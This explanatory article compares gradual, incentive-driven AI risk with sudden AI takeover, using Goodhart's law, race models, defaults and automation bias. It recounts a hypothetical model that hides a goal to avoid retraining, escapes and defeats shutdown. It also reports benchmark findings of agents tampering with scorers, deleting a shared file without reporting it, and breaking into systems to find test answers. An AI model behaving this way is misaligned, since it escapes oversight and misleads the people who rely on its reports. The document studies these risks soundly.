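# Slow, Incentive-Driven AI Risk and Sudden AI Takeover

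## What the two accounts say

Researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to endanger humanity disagree about how the harm would come. Some expect companies and governments to gradually hand more work to AI systems, for ordinary commercial and administrative reasons, until people can no longer steer the result. Others expect AI systems to seize control quickly. Neither has happened, so both groups argue largely through scenarios. Two simplified scenarios follow.

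In the first account, a supermarket chain gives its stock ordering to AI systems, which waste less food than the human buyers did. Rival chains copy the move or lose customers. Within ten years, farms, hauliers and banks have their own AI systems, which deal with one another directly because waiting for a person to approve each trade costs money. Contracts begin to treat trades as approved unless someone objects. The last buyers who could have done the job by telephone retire. Regulators receive the accurate reports they ask for, and food is cheap. Every AI system does what its owner asks at every step, but planting shifts towards whatever stores and ships most profitably. When a new government tries to put people back in charge, nobody knows how to run the food supply by hand any more, and switching off the AI systems would empty the shops in three days.

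In the second account, an AI company uses thousands of copies of its newest model to do its research. The model has passed every safety test, but training has left it with a goal that nobody at the company wanted, and it behaves well only because the engineers would retrain it if it didn't. One spring, the copies reach the point where an attempt to take control would probably succeed. They spread to computers outside the company, break into the networks of banks, power companies and armies, and pay people or deceive them into doing what software cannot. Five weeks later, the engineers try to shut the model down and find, as governments do, that their commands no longer have any effect.

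Both scenarios end with people unable to change course. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people lose control in both scenarios, but something else gains it only in a sudden takeover. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, and that AI far below superhuman ability could cause this. They also treat control as a matter of degree, so a group can lose it over one part of life and keep it over others.

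### Basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about stock levels, while an agent would check the levels, compare suppliers and place the order.

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The model in the second scenario is clearly misaligned, but the ordering agents in the first are not, at least not obviously. The problem in the first scenario is the *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what people want, as a test score is for learning. The agents' proxy was profit on each shelf, which stood in for a food supply people would be content with, and an agent can meet such a target exactly and still do harm.

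A *default* is the setting or procedure that applies when nobody chooses another, such as the automatic approval in those contracts. A *hidden dependency* is a component, supplier or skill that a system needs but that its operators have not recorded or tested. The ordering agents were a hidden dependency because the shops had come to need them and no one had tried a week without them.

The gravest outcome is an *existential catastrophe*, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows fellow philosopher Toby Ord in defining as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three such endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that the survivors can never repair, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence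 over the long-term future, though people could still be alive and well fed.

Ord added the condition that a catastrophe must be "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Read strictly, this condition excludes the slow account regardless of the evidence, and much of Kasirzadeh's paper argues against that exclusion.

### Where the two accounts came from

Kasirzadeh traces the fear of a machine takeover from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, the last of whom wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" in the 1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI system far more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown whatever its final goal, so even a system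 built to make paperclips could destroy humanity.

The slow account is newer and began partly as an objection to the sudden one. In March 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano opened his essay *What failure looks like* by describing the usual image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators. He wrote that failure would probably not look like that, and described two other possibilities. In one, society gets ever better at hitting measurable targets and slowly loses track of what the targets were for. In the other, AI systems that seek influence behave usefully for years, until a crisis sets off a sudden breakdown.

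Two years later the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His central story, the "Production Web", resembles the supermarket scenario above on a larger scale. It starts with management software that spreads because firms without it fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, and eventually they use up land, water and air that people need to live. Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate to keep up. All three end the same way, because competitive pressure drives the process regardless of which firm or program carries out each step.

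Kasirzadeh then named the two sides "decisive" and "accumulative". *Accumulative risk* is catastrophe reached through many smaller harms that together weaken society until it cannot recover. A year later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a slightly different risk, in which people permanently lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, with no planned seizure of power. Critics such as Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, group the two together, which is reasonable for many purposes. But Kasirzadeh's version ends in collapse, whereas the economy might grow throughout the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

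### Four questions in one

The distinction between slow and sudden AI risk involves four separate questions: how fast the harm happens, whether an AI system intends it, whether anyone could foresee it, and whether people could undo it afterwards. A scenario can combine the answers in almost any way.

The two accounts differ in speed. *Sudden takeover* means AI systems gaining decisive control over humanity within days to months, against human wishes, while the slow account runs over years or decades. The slow account can still end quickly, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where years of small harms lead to a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The speed of the harm is also distinct from the speed of AI progress, though writers often discuss them together. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven published scenarios and uses "fast" for those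 in which AI abilities jump within a very short period. Critch wrote both fast and slow stories and asked his readers not to dwell on the difference.

An AI system intends a harm, as the term is used here, when the harm is its goal or a step it selects on the way to its goal. This definition applies whether or not machines have feelings, and intent in this sense is different from malice. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that poorly specified objectives, human misuse and unsafe institutional incentives can all produce dangerous behaviour without any hostility in the machine.

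AI risks can be slow or sudden, and intended or unintended, and there are examples of all four combinations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates each route to catastrophe on several scales, and classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. That description fits the supermarket example but not the influence-seekers in Christiano's second story, which spend years making themselves useful because usefulness brings them influence.

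| | No AI system intends the harm | An AI system intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** (minutes to months) | A flash crash: automated trading programs react to one another and prices plunge within minutes | A takeover: a misaligned system seizes control within weeks, as in the second scenario |
| **Slow** (years to decades) | Critch's Production Web: competition removes people from one decision after another | Patient power-seeking: Christiano's influence-seekers look harmless while they gather influence |

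In their argument, the two camps mostly compare the top right cell with the bottom left. The other two cells show that the traits don't always occur together. A search for scheming AI systems would find nothing before a flash crash, and an alarm for sudden changes might not go off during a decade of patient power-seeking.

Both camps expect people to see the danger late. In the takeover account, the misaligned system hides it, while in the slow account most of the evidence is in the open but looks like success. Kulveit and colleagues imagine strong growth and rapid technical progress masking the shift of economic power away from people. Christiano doubted that there would be any one moment at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He added that if people promptly fix every small failure caused by the influence-seekers, they may never get the medium-sized accident that would have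 persuaded them to act. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a similar problem within a single organisation. When many AI agents run on one model, a single odd input can mislead all of them at once, and the person monitoring them sees them all confidently agree.

Recognising the danger would not be enough if people could not act on it, and the slow account can be challenged on this point. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met organised resistance, and he expects AI to meet it too. Kulveit and colleagues did consider why people would not simply notice and stop. They argue that companies with growing economic power would use it to shape policy and public opinion, weakening the institutions through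 which people might resist. Whether resistance or corporate influence would prevail is an open empirical question that neither paper settles.

Whether the harm can be undone matters more than how fast it happens in distinguishing a disaster from an existential catastrophe. Flash crashes are sudden, for example, but markets have recovered from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *Lock-in* means a state that people can no longer reverse without unbearable sacrifice.

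The two accounts explain lock-in differently. After a takeover, the AI systems in control would resist any attempt to remove them. In the slow account, dependence on AI can be enough. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a scenario in which humanity has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, has no other workforce to fall back on, and faces AI workers powerful enough to block a reversal. Eventually, he said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes." Delegation does not always lead to lock-in, however, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who delegate may keep real decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it.

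### What each side claims at its strongest

The best version of the takeover account depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers build AI systems that act without supervision, work across many fields and outperform people at planning, the properties that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies in its review of the threat models. The second is that developers cannot reliably give these systems the goals they intend. If both hold, control over people and resources would be useful for a wide range of possible goals, and a system able to plan would wait until an attempt to take control was likely to work. People might then be unable to recover from the first clear failure. It does not follow that every capable AI system must seek power, and careful defenders do not claim that it does.

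The strongest version of the slow account does not depend on the second supposition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. If AI takes over that work, the need disappears, even when each AI system does exactly what its designers intended. Firms and governments that kept people involved on principle would lose ground to those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not sufficient.

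The two accounts probably disagree most deeply about how much solving alignment would help. If engineers learned how to make every AI system pursue what its developers intended, most of the case for a sudden takeover would no longer apply, but the argument of Kulveit and colleagues would mostly still hold. Proponents of the slow account differ on this point. Christiano presented both of his stories as what happens if researchers fail to solve alignment, which implies that better alignment would help against the gradual danger as well.

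Many writers hold both accounts. Christiano described both in a single essay. Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced systems to guard against a decisive event, and a network of bodies to watch for accumulating harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. It also adds the deliberate release of highly autonomous AI systems by people, which doesn't fit neatly into either account.

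An early survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which Clarke and Martin summarised, shows the same spread. The researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16 percent to a sudden takeover by a single superintelligent system, 18 percent to Christiano's story of slow drift, and 16 percent to his story of influence-seekers and sudden breakdown. They gave 26 percent to war and misuse, and the remaining quarter to "other".

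## How incentives produce harm without a hostile AI

The ordering agents in the supermarket scenario did harm by hitting their target, profit on each shelf. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known modern wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from Hanoi under French rule, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed and supply more tails.

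*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. Each starts from a goal that somebody cares about and a proxy they use to pursue it.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, selecting for high scores also selects for luck. For example, if skill and luck vary equally among job applicants, an applicant who scores 4 points above average has an expected skill only 2 points above average. Any imperfect measure produces this gap, but an employer who knows the size of the error can allow for it, and choosing by score is still better than choosing at random.

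*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. An insurer could predict storm damage from such a gauge for years and then be badly wrong in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as especially worrying, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

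In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks, but the marks become a worse measure of what the pupils know. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be legend, is a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An AI agent rewarded for a score is in much the same position as the breeders, and like them it can cause harm without being hostile to the people who set the reward.

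### Ten units of effort

A simple example shows how much a score can differ from the value it is meant to measure. An agent has 10 units of effort to divide between real work and gaming the score. Each unit of real work adds 1 to both the score and the true value of the result. Each unit of gaming adds 2 to the score and subtracts 1 from the true value.

| Units spent on gaming | Score | True value |
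|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 |

Every unit that moves from work to gaming raises the score by 1 and lowers the true value by 2. An agent that maximises the score therefore games with all 10 units. The developer, who sees only the score, sees it double from 10 to 20, while the true value falls from 10 to −10 and the result becomes harmful. An agent too limited to discover gaming would have produced a true value of 10, so greater ability can make the outcome worse when the reward is flawed.

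El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far damages the goal. In the weak form, pushing further is merely useless. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that a "long tail", in which very large gaps are not extremely rare, favours the strong form.

Checking the agent's work may not reduce gaming at all if the developer catches too little of it. Suppose the developer catches 40 percent of the gaming and cancels the points it earned. A unit of gaming is still worth 1.2 points on average, more than a unit of work, so the agent still spends all its effort on gaming. Honest work earns more points only if the developer catches more than half of the gaming. Real agents don't switch so abruptly from gaming to honest work.

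### Reward hacking in current AI systems

*Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system scores well on its proxy in a way its designers did not intend. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching desired results, so a model can learn to keep using a shortcut that earned the reward in training.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. Its reward hacking results cover 20 models and show the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, so rates can differ greatly between models from the same company.

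According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring program, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

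Other testers have found the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and when testers asked about this afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out.

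Telling a model not to cheat only partly works. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the plainest instructions, 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those successes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more under them, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

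These numbers depend heavily on the test and the detection method. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about how any model behaves, so a low rate may mean that the model rarely cheated or that the tool missed cases.

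Estimating harm in the world from a cheating rate is harder still, because the rate measures how often an agent cheats and not how much damage follows. As an average, it also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. An agent with a 4 percent rate might cheat every time in one scenario out of 25, which its users could learn to avoid, or occasionally in every scenario. Harm could also grow while the rate stays flat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

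Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. It labelled only 217 as reward hacking and many more as "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so the collection can't show how often agents cause trouble.

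*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on small tasks predicts worse conduct on large ones. An Anthropic study from August 2026 offers some support for this. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The same article describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, so reward hacking can cause real damage, at least occasionally.

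But these tests cannot detect the failure the slow account depends on, because they compare an agent's conduct with what the person who set the task wanted. The supermarket's ordering agents would pass with a cheating rate of zero, since they did what their owners asked. An honest agent will pursue its owners' target even if that target is a poor proxy for what the public needs.

### Why careful firms may lose

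Companies choose such targets under pressure from rivals, and the same pressure affects how carefully they build AI. In a simple model, two AI firms can each be careful or careless about safety. The table shows each firm's payoff, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by being careless and 3 by being careful. If B is careless, A earns 2 by being careless and 1 by being careful. A earns more by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both are careless and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm wants to harm anyone, and the payoffs in the table exclude harm to people outside the two firms.

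Now suppose a regulator fines every careless firm 2. A careless firm then earns 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 0 instead of 2 against a careless one. A careful firm earns 3 and 1 in the same situations, so being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 would be enough if it were always enforced, because a firm gains only 1 by being careless. But if careless firms escape the fine of 2 more than half the time, the expected fine drops below 1 and being careless is again the better choice.

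Two firms that compete year after year might stay careful without a regulator if each threatens to turn careless for good once the other cheats. With these payoffs, the threat works if both firms value next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. Each firm must also be able to see whether the other is being careful, which is difficult when the work takes place inside a private laboratory.

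*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the idea to a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

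When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the best level of safety follows from weighing two effects. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team takes on an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

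*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

More surprisingly, knowledge increases the risk, which in the same two-team race rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know their own skill or each other's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

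The model cannot be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, because it assumes that skimping on safety causes disasters and that the winner takes everything. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Its most useful result may be that self-interest alone does not stop teams from cutting corners, even though they too would lose everything in a disaster.

### Competition among companies run by AI

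A few firms might still agree to slow their race. That is harder in the Production Web, Critch's story of competing automated companies, where the process doesn't depend on any one company. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop a single member. Shutting down one company in the web would similarly leave a gap for its competitors to fill.

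Goodhart's law applies here to whole companies. Each firm in the web roughly maximises production, but its actual objectives are opaque networks of numbers. Training shaped those networks early on, when productive habits and human welfare still went together. Board members become less and less sure whether their companies serve people or merely appease them.

Audits, regulation and lawsuits all fail to correct the harm. Automated firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. In another version, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and prosper, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. Lawyers struggle to bring a case because under US competition policy, for example, a case depends on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting plenty of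 cheap goods. By the time the damage is obvious, people depend on the companies for basic needs.

Critch offers this as a story, and it depends on governments failing for a long time and in many places at once. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes produced races to the top, and that its effects probably differ between industries.

### Whether markets reward safety

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that ordinary incentives favour human control of AI. They predict that market forces will be the main reason companies keep people in charge, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." An agent that took its orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

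Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit that was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these results. However, the sample is only four companies, including Tesla, whose outcome is undecided, and it was regulators who dealt Cruise the decisive blow. The example is therefore stronger evidence that markets reward safety when backed by a credible penalty than that they do so alone.

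Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They list industries that raced to the bottom, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and explain that companies could push the cost of poor safety onto others while customers had no good way to judge safety. The races ended once regulation made companies bear that cost, as the penalty does in the two-firm game.

Companies released models that cheated in more than half of the test runs in Gray Swan's tracker, which complicates the claim that unreliable systems fail early. But buyers had little independent information to compare the models, and reputation may need a public ranking to work.

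It is less clear whether these incentives deter the harms in the slow account. A penalty deters less when it comes late. If a firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a penalty of 2 that arrives after eight years is worth about 0.93 today, less than the 1 it gains by being careless. A penalty is also less likely when the harm is spread thinly. A product that costs ten million people £1 each does £10 million of damage, but few of them will notice and hardly anyone will sue.

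Very large harms also weaken the incentive, because a company cannot lose more than it has. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Liability could recover at most about 16 percent of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related exception for firms so large that their failure would bring down much else, and they exclude military AI from their argument.

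Reputation also depends on people finding out what a company did. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report to the European authorities. The incident involved RubyGems, a service that distributes shared software. LawAI attributes the lack of a report partly to uncertainty about what the law requires. The incident did become public, so secrecy delayed the effect on OpenAI's reputation but did not prevent it.

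Defenders of the market view can reply that delays in regulation are normal. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that new technologies usually go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the most consequential work, which would give regulators time. Their adoption figures date from August 2024, when generative AI accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours in the United States, and they list the speed of adoption as something to keep watching.

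Regulators caught up with steamboats and meatpacking because the injuries were visible and people could trace them to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media, where TikTok's success pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and where regulators have been slow to act. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, but researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect users. A regulator would have to show which harm a company had caused before penalising it for carelessness.

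## How default settings come to make decisions

Competition can explain why a company ships a careless setting, but customers could change it and usually don't. In the supermarket scenario, silence counted as approval under the contracts and people stayed silent, so AI systems traded without supervision even though no farmer or banker had decided that they should.

### Why people keep the default

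In 2003 the decision researchers Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. One group was told that residents were donors unless they opted out, and another that residents were donors only if they opted in. A third group had to choose without a default. White (2021) reports in *The Limits of Defaults* that 82 percent of the opt-out group chose to donate, compared with 42 percent of the opt-in group and 79 percent of the group with no default. Compared with having no default, the opt-in default cut the share of donors by almost half, while the opt-out default changed little because most people were willing to donate anyway.

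Real countries differ even more. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports sign-up rates in the high nineties in opt-out countries and far lower rates in opt-in countries. But the opt-out totals include everyone who has never thought about the question, so they measure how many people a default covers rather than how many it persuaded.

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons why defaults stick. The first is ease, because keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it means finding the menu and understanding the options. The second is endorsement, because people read the default as advice from someone who knows the product. The third is endowment, because people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains. For example, someone may be reluctant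 to revoke an AI agent's default access to their email even if they would never have granted it themselves.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, each comparing an opt-out default with an opt-in one. On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no clear effect, and two showing lower uptake under the opt-out default. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when the default worked through endorsement or endowment. White notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

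Suppose a company ships an AI agent to a million users and 90 percent of them never change a particular setting. The company's choice then applies to 900,000 installations, but it changes fewer outcomes than that because many of those users would have picked the same setting themselves. If the average effect from the meta-analysis applied, reversing the default would change the setting for about 270,000 users. That effect may not apply here, since Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2017, before anyone used AI agents of this kind.

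### Settings that matter in an AI agent

The most obvious default is what an agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Other products take the person out of some approvals. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes the final decision on borderline actions to a second AI agent.

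Another default determines what data the agent can reach. The simplest option is to give an agent the same access as the person using it, which is convenient but often far more than the task needs. An employee may be able to open thousands of files, and an agent that only has to summarise one meeting can open them too. This matters because 69 percent of the deployed agents surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) retrieve confidential data. Some of the teams interviewed for the paper chose narrower access. One let its agent read the company's live systems and write bug reports, but not change anything.

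Logging gets less attention, perhaps because its absence causes no trouble until something goes wrong. A user who finds an agent too intrusive can restrict it later, but turning on logging later won't show what the agent has already done. Without a log, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent, its user or an intruder deleted a file.

Developers also decide whether safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are on by default. They sometimes leave them off in internal tests, which mattered in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

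These settings also interact. An agent that acts without asking does limited damage if it can only read public documents, but more if it can change the company's accounts and those changes aren't logged.

### How approval turns into a habit

Asking for approval protects people only if they consider the request. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 percent of the time, and even the most experienced were right less than half the time, so expertise did not make the human check reliable.

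*Approval fatigue*, by contrast, comes from repetition. A person who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests.

A 93 percent approval rate looks alarming but is hard to interpret. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful user might reject 70, including all 10 harmful ones. A bored user who rejects 70 at random will stop fewer than one harmful request on average. Both users approve 93 percent of requests. To tell them apart, a company would have to insert requests it knows are harmful and count how many its users reject.

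Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. Resilient Cyber, drawing on Anthropic's data, reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 sessions do so more than 40 percent of the time. The longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, but the median stretch lasted about 45 seconds.

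But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a move from checking each step to intervening when something looks unusual. This may well be a better use of attention than approving everything, but it works only for mistakes that the user notices in time, and deleting a file takes less than a second.

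Anthropic calls the trend a steady accumulation of trust, and believes that people still give models less freedom than the models can handle. The company sells the agent and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it points out that some users may just be adjusting the product to suit themselves. The data show what users allowed but not how often they were right to allow it, so they can't establish whether the trust is justified.

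### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Few organisations say in advance when they will stop checking an AI system's work. Utah has done so for a pilot that began in October 2026, in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from approved treatments for the skin, not pills, and can't treat severe acne.

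*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the schedule by number of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the conditions for each stage.

| Stage | Schedule | State office's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients: a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
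| 2 | A further stage covering 500 patients: the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily | Weekly review afterwards, once physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" |
| 3 | Physicians check a weekly sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The two accounts differ on how many physicians review the prescriptions and how often, but both give the same order. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to refuse or hand the case to a person.

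The biggest change comes between stages 1 and 2, when the default reverses. In stage 1 a prescription doesn't go out until a physician acts, whereas in stage 2 it goes out unless the AI stops itself, and the physician finds out later.

The evidence for that step is mainly the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, which can mislead, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, told Fortune (2026) that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the system's recommendations to renew. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the figure rose to 97 percent after a second physician's review, but Human Progress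 explains that this counts every case in which at least one of the two physicians agreed. A system with these results would meet Nolla's 95 percent threshold only if agreement from either physician were enough.

Automation bias could inflate either figure, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it. A fairer test would have physicians decide some cases before seeing the AI's choice, then compare how often they disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with one another. Utah has adopted part of this idea in *Regulatory Relief Process*, where the state office tells companies to publish the disagreement rate between AI and physicians alongside a measured rate of disagreement between physicians.

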